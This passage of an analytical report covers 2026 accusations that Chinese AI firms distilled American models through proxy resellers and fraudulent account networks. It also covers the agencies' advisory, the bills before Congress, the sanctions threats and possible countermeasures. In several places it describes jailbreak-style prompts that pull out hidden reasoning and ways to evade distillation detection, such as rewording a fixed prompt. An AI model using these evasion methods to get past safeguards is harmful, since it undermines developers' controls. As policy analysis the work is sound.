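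On the same day, Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to get Gemini to write out its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Fox News reported that Google blamed private companies and "state-aligned actors". But in its summary, Google (2026) attributed the extraction attempts to private entities around the world and said it hadn't seen direct attacks on frontier models from advanced persistent threat groups (state-linked hackers). Google's account is the least specific of the February disclosures and the only one that presents distillation as a worldwide practice rather than a mainly Chinese one.

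### What Anthropic counted

In its February report, Anthropic attributed about four fifths of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than a fifth of the number of samples, 800,000, that it had used to fine-tune R1. Anthropic says DeepSeek sought reasoning and grading from Claude, and also asked it for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Moonshot sought coding, data analysis, image understanding and agentic skills, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks with software tools.

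Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is consistent with copying the latest capabilities, though ordinary customers also switch quickly to a better model. Anthropic also found that the traffic matched MiniMax's public product plans, which is stronger evidence of copying.

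The June letter concerned Alibaba alone. Anthropic addressed it to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, before a hearing on AI, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the campaign targeted Claude's software engineering and agentic reasoning capabilities.

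*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's threat report of 10 September, gave much larger figures. Its counts for five companies total about 190 million exchanges, but they cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months. On average, Alibaba sent about 1.6 million exchanges a day, DeepSeek 860,000, Moonshot 250,000, Zhipu 200,000 and Xiaomi 20,000. DeepSeek allegedly sent 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had attributed to it in the February report.

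The two Alibaba counts are hard to reconcile. The June letter reported 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, or 640,000 a day. If that traffic was even, about 23 million of those exchanges fell in May and early June, which leaves about 128 million for the remaining eight weeks of the September count, or 2.3 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its daily traffic or Anthropic later identified spring traffic that it had missed. The account numbers are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic mentioned almost 25,000 accounts in June, but in September it described a first pool of nearly 5,000 and gave no total for the second.

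Anthropic says that at the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Software must have sent most of them, but programs that use Claude for ordinary coding also send many requests, so volume alone doesn't prove distillation.

Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu and says that Zhipu used most of them to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. But Anthropic counts only 770,609 exchanges passing through the program that did the cleaning, and it doesn't explain the difference.

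Not every exchange was used as a training example, either. Zhipu used Claude partly to grade other models' answers and filter data, and Alibaba used it to help build training environments and study model designs. Anthropic includes this work in its description of the campaigns, but some of it is better described as using a rival's product for research than as training a model on Claude's answers, even if Anthropic's terms forbid both.

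### Proxy resellers and account networks

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so none of these companies could open an account with it directly. They mostly used proxy resellers, which sell access to a model through accounts that hide who is using it. In China these services are called "transfer stations".

A reseller has a large number of accounts, many of them opened under false identities or paid for with stolen cards. Some resellers also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. The customer sends a prompt to the reseller, which passes it to Claude through one of its accounts and sends back the answer. Anthropic sees the reseller's account and apparent location, but not the customer. If Anthropic bans the account, the reseller moves the traffic to another.

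Anthropic calls such networks "hydra clusters" because banning one account does little to stop them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that Chinese companies used both cloud providers and services that offer many models through one interface. The agencies say the companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which cost less than paying for each request.

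Most of a reseller's customers may have nothing to do with distillation. Lawfare lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the people who pay for these services, because they have no lawful way to use American models from China. Their ordinary use makes distillers harder to detect. Lawfare also reports that intermediaries fake identity documents and, when that fails, recruit real people in low-income countries to pass the checks. In an unrelated case, Anthropic found that one account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An investigator who assumed the account had a single user would have mistaken the activity of all these customers for one person's.

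Resellers can also save the exchanges that pass through their accounts and sell them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from data vendors. A company can buy transcripts without ever sending Claude a prompt, so the exchange counts don't include this trade. A reseller's ordinary customers may also have helped train Chinese models without knowing it.

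Anthropic says that MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company. The service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and doesn't disclose its owner. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect exchanges for training. That is a reasonable suspicion, but selling American models in China is also profitable, and a company doing it for the money would have good reasons to hide its name.

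### Customers' requests sent to Claude

According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly used Claude to answer some of the requests that customers sent to its own model, Kimi. Moonshot forwarded these requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts and returned Claude's answers under Kimi's name. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted reasoning from them to train its models.

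Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same more selectively, by picking out customers who were using its models through other companies' coding tools and forwarding some of their requests. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, but saved their sessions and later ran them through Claude to produce training data.

Real requests are valuable to a distiller because they contain long, untidy tasks that are hard to invent in large numbers. They also contain private information. Anthropic describes a user it believes is linked to the Chinese military, who asked what he thought was Kimi to analyse camera footage of one person. Another user exposed working passwords for a Russian government database through DeepSeek. If Anthropic is right, the customers' data went to an American company without their knowledge, and the company read enough of it to describe it publicly.

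Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) presents the forwarding as Anthropic's allegation. Outsiders could have tested the allegation at the time, since Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' weights. A researcher could have run the downloaded model, sent the same prompts to it and to the company's API, and compared the answers. A clear mismatch would have shown that something other than the published model was answering. Checking afterwards is much harder, unless customers kept their answers and know which version they were supposed to be using.

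Training may not have been the only motive. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new users a few days after it launched Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity. A company short of capacity might forward requests to keep its service running. Anthropic doesn't say when the ten days were, so outsiders can't tell whether they coincided with the shortage.

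### How Anthropic traced the traffic

An investigator must show that many accounts are linked, then connect them to a company, then show what the company did with the model's answers, and each step is harder than the last.

Anthropic first used patterns of behaviour to group accounts that seemed to belong to the same customer. Accounts that it linked to DeepSeek sent similar traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. In the summer, Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that it had linked to Alibaba and saw the traffic move quickly to another pool, which suggests that the same customer was behind both.

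Anthropic connected accounts with companies by comparing network addresses and the technical data attached to each request, and in some cases by asking other companies that had seen the same users. It says the technical data let it trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Such details are much better evidence than a Chinese network address, which any reseller's customer might have. But how strong this evidence is depends on what the data contained, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed.

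Shared networks make it harder to tell which company sent which traffic. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a count of everything in that pool would attribute other companies' exchanges to Alibaba. Anthropic may have sorted the requests one by one, but it doesn't describe its method, and the largest number in the dispute depends on that method.

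Anthropic's evidence about the final step is uneven. In February Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains to the Chinese companies were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that Anthropic couldn't measure them precisely. In September the company went further, stating that Alibaba had used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It may know this from the requests. Alibaba used Claude to develop its training systems, and SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and supervise training runs, so both would have shown Anthropic some of their code and plans. Anthropic doesn't give this explanation, but it is plausible.

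Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its analysis. Anthropic published domain names and a network address that other investigators can look up for a network of fake dating apps described in the same September report, but it published no comparable list for the distillation cases. Caution is understandable because distillers could use the details to avoid detection. Still, the MiniCPM team's evidence in the Llama 3-V affair of 2024 was much easier for outsiders to judge.

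The reports also support one another less than their number suggests. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each observed their own systems, and all three describe attempts to obtain hidden reasoning, which corroborates the general practice. But the government's accusations may not be independent, since Anthropic told Fox News that it had shared its findings with government bodies. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it supported chip export controls and was asking Congress to act.

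### The agencies' advisory and its dates

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest claim of the year, writing that distillation formed "the core" of Chinese companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement", and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. Klein had said in February that Anthropic had no evidence of direct coordination by Beijing. Both statements can be true, because resellers operate openly in China and the government could know about distillation without organising it.

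The agencies infer how important distillation is from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of requests measures only how much material a company collected, so it can't establish how much the company's model depends on that material. The advisory also recommends that American companies take measures such as altering the answers they give to suspected distillers.

Its list of sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 includes models that came out after the original R1 and V3. The agencies state that DeepSeek collected data for these models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" from 12 American models. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Of the 12, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available by then, along with "GPT-4 Mini" if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini. The original R1 can't have been trained on output from Claude 3.7, which appeared in February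 2025, or from Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed in July, August and late September.

The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025, an updated R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. The May version of R1 could have learned from Claude 3.7 or an early Gemini 2.5, and V3.2 from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. This reading fits the order of release but not the stated period, which ends before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed. The same passage describes R1 as a model released in early 2025. The agencies probably combined material about several versions and gave it the wrong dates.

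The list also leaves out OpenAI's o1, the model at the centre of the suspicions in January 2025. If the list is complete, it supports the weaker claim that the original V3 and R1 learned from answers by GPT-4 or GPT-4o. That claim is consistent with DeepSeek's denial to *Nature*'s referees, as long as the answers contained no worked reasoning.

Other entries also raise doubts. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about three weeks after M2 came out, so here too they may have meant a later version of M2. They list Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and "Nano Banana", a nickname for the same model, as separate sources for Moonshot. Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gave away under a licence that permits distillation.

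These mistakes make the advisory unreliable about which model was distilled from which, but they don't refute the charge that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale.

### Kimi K3 and OpenAI's accusation

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight language model at the time, and it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several tests, according to The Insider. Within days, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had developed Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model. He said Moonshot had an internal system for switching quickly between ways of accessing American models. He also accused the company of acquiring servers with export-restricted Nvidia chips and of using more such chips in Thailand.

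Outside researchers objected that the government had shown no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wouldn't confirm the charge (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

The public evidence was K3's own answers. Users shared a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its responses. As with DeepSeek's V3, a model can pick up another's name from conversations posted on the web. Anthropic's later allegation offers another explanation. If Moonshot was forwarding some requests to Claude, Claude itself may have answered users who asked Kimi for its name. Only tests on K3's weights, which Moonshot had promised to publish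 on 27 July, can rule out this second explanation.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim about Fable, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's account two days later didn't support this. It stated that only one distillation case in its report involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it described attempts on Fable in Zhipu's case. Zhipu wanted Fable's hacking abilities, gave up when Anthropic's safeguards interfered, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic's description of Moonshot's campaign refers to Opus. The government may have had other evidence, such as transcripts that Moonshot obtained elsewhere, but it didn't publish any.

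On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models too (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said that users had manipulated its models into showing reasoning that it normally hides. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI*, more than 4,000 users sent up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, and more than 15,000 users sent similar prompts in all. OpenAI had stopped the activity by 28 July. Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026) describes more than 10,000 "attacks", but nobody had broken into OpenAI's systems.

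OpenAI was more cautious than the headlines about who was responsible. It couldn't determine whether all the users belonged to one group, and it linked only a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. The two-day peak averaged about four requests per user, which could mean that one customer spread its work across a reseller's accounts or that many unrelated people tried a trick they had heard about.

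The dates also limit what Moonshot can have gained for K3. The campaign began at low volume on 1 July, two weeks before K3's launch, and peaked eight days after it. The requests made in late July could have helped a later model, but not the already released K3.

Some evidence comes from people outside the accusing companies. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes a paper by eight researchers who found indications that Kimi and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 may have benefited from American models' hidden reasoning. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* cites a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which bypassed several models' training about their own identity and scored how readily each revealed a foreign origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 scored at or near the top. But these are older models, and the test can't distinguish deliberate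 distillation from text picked up on the web.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in July that the government had found American watermarks in many Chinese models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to its model's text, and a student model trained on enough of that text may reproduce the pattern. Watermarks would be stronger evidence of copying than the name a model gives itself. To check Bessent's claim, outsiders would need to know which watermarks the government found and in which models.

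### What the accused companies answered

The accused companies said little. DeepSeek hadn't publicly responded to OpenAI's February memo when The Next Web wrote about it in the spring. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't replied to Fox News when it published Anthropic's first accusations, and Euronext reported that Alibaba didn't immediately answer a request for comment on the June letter. According to Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema*, Moonshot hadn't publicly answered OpenAI's charge when the technology site The Register covered it. The Chinese government responded more directly, calling such claims groundless.

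An accused company may stay silent whether or not the charge is true, because a detailed denial may require it to reveal how it trains its models and an admission may invite sanctions. But its silence leaves no competing account to compare with the accusers' figures. DeepSeek's denial to *Nature*'s referees in 2025 was about R1, so it doesn't address claims about traffic in July 2026.

Moonshot attributed K3's progress to two design changes and "improved training and data recipes". One design change reduces the computing resources needed to handle long texts, and the other lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's claim that, together, the design changes and recipes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model. Moonshot has published the design changes, so other developers can test them.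 Any distilled answers would be in the data recipes, but Moonshot hadn't disclosed its training data when K3 launched.

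## April to October 2026: shared detection, restricted access and threats of sanctions

By spring 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all accused outsiders of distilling their models. A distiller could spread its requests over all three companies, each of which could see only the requests that reached its own servers. On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the companies had begun to share information about suspected distillation. Later that month the White House issued a memorandum and a House committee approved a bill, and in July the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions.

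### What the companies share

The companies exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg learned of the exchange from unnamed sources. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) says the companies announced it publicly and will report openly on Chinese attempts to take their information. The Forum has published rules for exchanges between its members, but the rules don't mention distillation.

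The rules come from a voluntary agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025, a year before Bloomberg's report. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part so far. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information they may exchange: weaknesses in models, threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Distillation fits best under threats, which cover unauthorized access to models, including possible attackers and the technical signs of an attack. A member could therefore pass on the network addresses or payment details behind a group of fraudulent accounts.

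Suppose, using invented figures, that each company investigates any payment card whose accounts send more than 1,000 requests a day. A distiller uses the same card at three companies and sends 900 requests a day to each, 2,700 in all, so no company notices anything unusual. If the companies compare scrambled card numbers and daily totals, they find the distiller at once.

Frontier Model Forum members may use shared information for only nine purposes, such as detecting threats, improving safeguards and spotting unauthorized access. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explicitly limits most of these to safety and security. This limit is awkward to apply to distillation, because blocking a copier also protects a company's sales. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements in safety and security, but gives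 no examples or figures.

The Frontier Model Forum published its guidance on distillation six weeks before Bloomberg's report. The guidance lists the methods of copying and the abilities that copiers most often want: mathematics and science, coding with software tools, image understanding and general reasoning. It gives no threshold at which a company should become suspicious.

### The limits of competition law

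American competition law lets rivals exchange some information, but not use the exchange to fix prices or divide up customers. In the card example, the daily totals show how much business a customer does with each company, information that rivals normally keep from one another. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that the companies still shared little about distillation because they weren't sure what the law allowed.

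Just Security expects narrow exchanges of information about fraudulent accounts and attack methods to pass the "rule of reason" test, in which a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. But the outcome depends on the facts of each case, so a company's lawyers can't be certain of it in advance and tend to limit what their colleagues send.

The US government has solved a similar problem in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that competition law shouldn't prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyberattacks, and the following year Congress passed a law protecting such sharing. The Just Security article's author belongs to the Law Reform Institute, which asked the two agencies for a comparable statement on distillation. The article also suggests that Congress protect the sharing of information about AI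 security risks, either in the new distillation bill or when renewing the 2015 law, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

Such a protection would probably not cover an agreement to slow development. Companies that warn each other about a stolen card still compete for customers, but an agreement to release models less often would restrict what they sell, which competition law centrally aims to prevent. Even joint countermeasures could cause legal difficulties, because a court might see a boycott if the three companies agreed to refuse the same customers, or an agreement to offer a worse product if they agreed to hide their models' reasoning.

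### The White House memorandum

On 23 April Michael Kratsios sent government departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Asia Times quotes him as writing that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

Kratsios promised that the government would share what it knew about distillers with American companies, help the companies coordinate, and work with them on best practices for detection and defence. He also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum imposed no penalties, although PBS headlined its report *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, mocked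 the administration for promising to explore measures instead of taking them.

The Next Web notes that Trump planned to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, three weeks later, which may explain some of this caution. Still, on 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the AI policy institute IAPS, urged the White House to add specific measures to hold distillers accountable and to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

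Kratsios also claimed that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This goes further than the companies' argument that a student model learns little about refusing dangerous requests, because it alleges intent. The quoted passage contains no evidence of that intent.

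In June, Trump signed a further directive, NSPM-11. It orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect American models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. As was typical of Washington's response, the administration wanted to slow China down while speeding up its own side.

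### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

On 15 April, House members introduced the main bill on distillation. ASIS International reports that OpenAI and Anthropic executives told the House Foreign Affairs Committee they had detected distillation from China on their platforms. The committee approved the bill without objection on 22 April, one day before Kratsios signed his memorandum.

The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The government would also have to record any help from foreign governments, publish a list of the attackers, and report to Congress every year for three years. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to put the companies and some of their majority-owned affiliates on the Entity List. The president could also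 block all their property under American jurisdiction.

Just Security defends this discretion. If sanctions followed automatically, the president couldn't offer to hold them back in exchange for an end to the copying. Just Security also considers the investigation useful in itself, because the public record doesn't yet show how much any particular Chinese company depends on distillation. The government's findings could help settle that question, but only if it published enough evidence for others to check them.

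Critics doubt that it would. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news article, describes two main objections. First, the bill's definition of an attack depends too much on a breach of the developer's terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a developer could in effect widen a federal offence by changing its terms. Critics would prefer a definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. Second, the government could name a company based mostly on the claims of the developer that accused it. Critics want a public summary of the evidence in every case.

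The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. Its best chance was to become part of the annual defence bill. On 14 July the Senate fell short of the votes needed to begin debate on its version of the defence bill, and on 22 July the House passed its own by 219 votes to 206, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. The Senate still had only a committee version in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' texts in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three measures on China to the final text, all concerning chips or chipmaking equipment, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher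 curbs on Nvidia*.

Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced a second, milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on 22 October, and the House sent it to its science committee. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for detecting one, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Such a definition was still missing in October, so the earlier counts of "attacks" may be imprecise.

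Supporters of both bills use the argument made for secrecy, that a longer lead leaves more time for safety. Whitesides said that every month without theft is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". Hansen also wants more time to develop American models safely. But as Just Security and MeriTalk describe the bills, neither would require an American developer to spend the extra time on safety.

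### Sanctions threatened and withheld

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most direct threat so far in July (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 21 July 2026), in the same week as the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. Bessent wrote on X that the government supported open-source AI, but that "open source is not open season on American IP". He added that if Chinese companies' covert distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Güldoğan, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*, 2026).

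The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report from June, reported that a committee of officials from several departments had approved DeepSeek, one of the accused companies, for the Entity List in 2025, along with more than 100 other companies. The Commerce Department held off to avoid angering Beijing, according to two people familiar with the matter. It had added no companies to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Officials had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and of seeking restricted chips through shell companies, so a listing would not necessarily have been a punishment for distillation.

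In mid-November, Hansen was still asking the government to list the accused laboratories, which suggests that Bessent's threat had not led to any designations. The delay is understandable, since China dominates the supply of rare earths that American manufacturers need, but it weakens Just Security's case for discretion. The threat of sanctions gives Washington leverage only if Chinese companies believe it might impose them, and they have reason to doubt that after months without a new listing.

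A listing also wouldn't directly stop the copying, because Anthropic already refuses to serve Chinese companies and they reach Claude through intermediaries. It would make other American goods, software and technology harder for them to get. Blocking sanctions would hurt Chinese companies more, by disrupting payments and hosting. They would also hurt American companies that had built products on Chinese open-weight models, because those companies wouldn't know whether they could keep dealing with the models' developers. Just Security also warns that Chinese developers learn from each other's published models and methods, so sanctioning one company wouldn't undo what others have already learned from it.

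The copied companies took their complaints to Congress and the public. None of the accusations they published between February and September 2026 was made in a lawsuit. If LawAI is right that a trade-secret claim would very probably fail, a suit would have to rely on contract or fraud. The company would then have to prove in court who was behind the accounts, which would require disclosing some of its detection methods.

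### Countermeasures and honest customers

Developers can check who their customers are, watch how they use a model, or make its answers less useful for training. Each measure also affects people who don't intend to copy anything.

Identity checks are easy for a company in a supported country with valid documents, but they are a serious obstacle for a student without an accepted document, or for anyone who doesn't want to give an AI company a scan of their face. Usage monitoring doesn't affect customers until a program flags their accounts as suspicious. Anthropic's Jacob Klein looks for accounts that send thousands of requests instead of dozens, and for large numbers of accounts that appear at the same time (Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*).

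A repeated prompt is a stronger sign. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic says the accounts it linked to Alibaba all used one fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning. Such a prompt can reveal a single customer behind thousands of accounts and separate that customer's requests from other traffic on the same accounts. But a distiller can have a language model reword the prompt for every request, and probably will once it knows how it was detected.

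Because distillers are rare, even an accurate detector mostly flags honest customers. If 2,000 of a million accounts belong to distillers, a program that flags 90% of those accounts and only 1% of the others will flag 1,800 distillers and 9,980 honest customers. Honest customers then make up 85% of the flagged accounts. A developer that banned every flagged account would lose more than five honest customers for each distiller it removed. Asking for identification instead would lose fewer customers, but the better-organised distillers would pass the check.

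**Hidden and altered reasoning.** Developers had already hidden most reasoning traces by 2025, at some cost to programmers who used them to find errors. A developer can go further and alter the text itself, which the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended in September for suspected distillers. Researchers proposed one way to do this in 2025, called antidistillation sampling. The model normally chooses each token $x$ with probability $p(x)$. With this method it chooses in proportion to

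$$p(x)\,e^{\lambda\,\Delta(x)}$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is an estimate of how much a student model's performance would suffer from training on that token, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the developer cares. Suppose the model would choose between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the second would harm a student ($\Delta=1$) while the first would not ($\Delta=0$). With $\lambda=0.5$, the chance of the second rises to 52%. With $\lambda=2$, it rises to 83%, and the model now usually writes something that it would normally have thought second best. The developer must therefore choose between protecting its model and serving its customers well.

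Estimating $\Delta$ also requires a stand-in for the student, because the developer doesn't have the distiller's model. If the real student is very different from the stand-in, the altered text may do it little harm. A distiller who can check final answers will also discard traces with wrong answers. The method works best against someone who collects text in bulk and trains on it without checking it.

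A developer could also send suspicious requests to a weaker model without telling the customer. That would spoil a distiller's data cheaply, and the distiller might not notice for a while. But an honest customer flagged by mistake wouldn't notice either, and would pay full price for the weaker model. A hospital or bank testing a model before relying on it would be testing the wrong one, and a researcher would publish the weaker model's score as the stronger model's. Open refusal is fairer to people flagged by mistake, since they can complain, but a distiller who is refused knows to move to another account.

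In June, partly to prevent distillation, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from public use. A law-technology company sued, members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and the department rescinded the controls by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Uren thinks the controls would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using the models.

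### Whether the resale market defeats them

Uren argues that anything short of such a ban will fail, because distillers are only one group of customers in a large and profitable market. Chinese users who can't buy Claude directly pay resellers as little as a tenth of the official price. The resellers can afford this because they collect free credits from new accounts, split one subscription among many users and sell logs of their customers' conversations.

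An investigator who looks for one company sending millions of similar requests will find nothing if thousands of programmers and students send them for their own purposes. The logs exist whether or not any developer ordered them. To cut off the supply of logs, Anthropic would have to shut down the whole market, and demand for Claude in China would remain.

Klein replies that stopping the practice completely is very hard, but slowing it is worth the effort. His view gets some support from two weaknesses of the logs. A developer that buys them can't choose the questions, and some resellers charge for a frontier model but send the request to a cheaper one. A buyer may therefore pay for Claude's answers and get those of an open-weight model it could have downloaded for free. Targeted campaigns don't have these problems, which may be why companies allegedly kept running them even though logs were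 for sale.

The value of a delay depends on its purpose. In the earlier example of a leader with a four-month lead, each further month is worth $100 million, so a defence that slows the follower by one month easily pays for itself. But the safety work in that example takes six months, so even with a five-month lead, the leader can't finish it alone without falling behind. Klein can therefore be right about the commercial value of slowing copiers down even if the delay is too short to bring the safety benefit that Whitesides and Hansen expect.

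Uren thinks action against particular companies is more promising than better defences, and Anthropic pointed out to lawmakers that Alibaba has shares listed in New York and does business in the United States. But Uren doubts that Washington will risk its trade relationship with China over distillation. The US government has so far added no companies to the Entity List for distillation, which supports his view.

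### Beijing's reply

The Chinese government maintains that distillation is standard practice in the AI industry and that American companies distil Chinese models too. It has also warned of countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. State media called the American companies' cooperation a sign of "anxiety over China's rapid progress", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly argues that Washington was using distillation to justify a new round of technology controls because it was uneasy about China's advances, especially its open-source models.

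American officials accept the first part of this reply, as their September advisory shows, and the Forum credits distillation in its guidance with much of the progress in small models. The disagreement is about fake accounts, stolen cards and broken terms of service, which neither a general defence of distillation nor the commentary about motives addresses. Washington may well be uneasy about Chinese models, but that has no bearing on whether Moonshot or Alibaba copied Claude.

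The threat of countermeasures is more substantial. Beijing showed in 2025 that it could cut off rare earths, and fear of its reaction reportedly kept DeepSeek off the Entity List. In the theory of coordination, a follower has little to offer or withhold because it has no lead to lose. China has more leverage than that because it can respond to AI restrictions by restricting mineral exports.

### Copying by American developers

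The charge that Americans distil Chinese models is easy to believe, since the best-known Chinese models have open weights. Thinking Machines, an American AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has reportedly used outputs of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If so, the case differs from those Anthropic describes, because anyone can download K2.5 and generate answers on their own computers. Its licence permits nearly any use and requires only very large commercial users to display the model's name. The Forum would count this as authorized distillation, and American developers can gain a great deal from it without deceiving anyone.

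Closer American parallels exist, but the models copied were American. In 2023 Stanford researchers built Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model wrote for less than $500. They restricted Alpaca to non-commercial use partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models. Researchers at several American universities trained another model, Vicuna, on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT's users had shared online. Like a Chinese developer that buys a reseller's logs, they did not need to send the prompts themselves. Both teams disclosed where their data came from, and neither was running a business.

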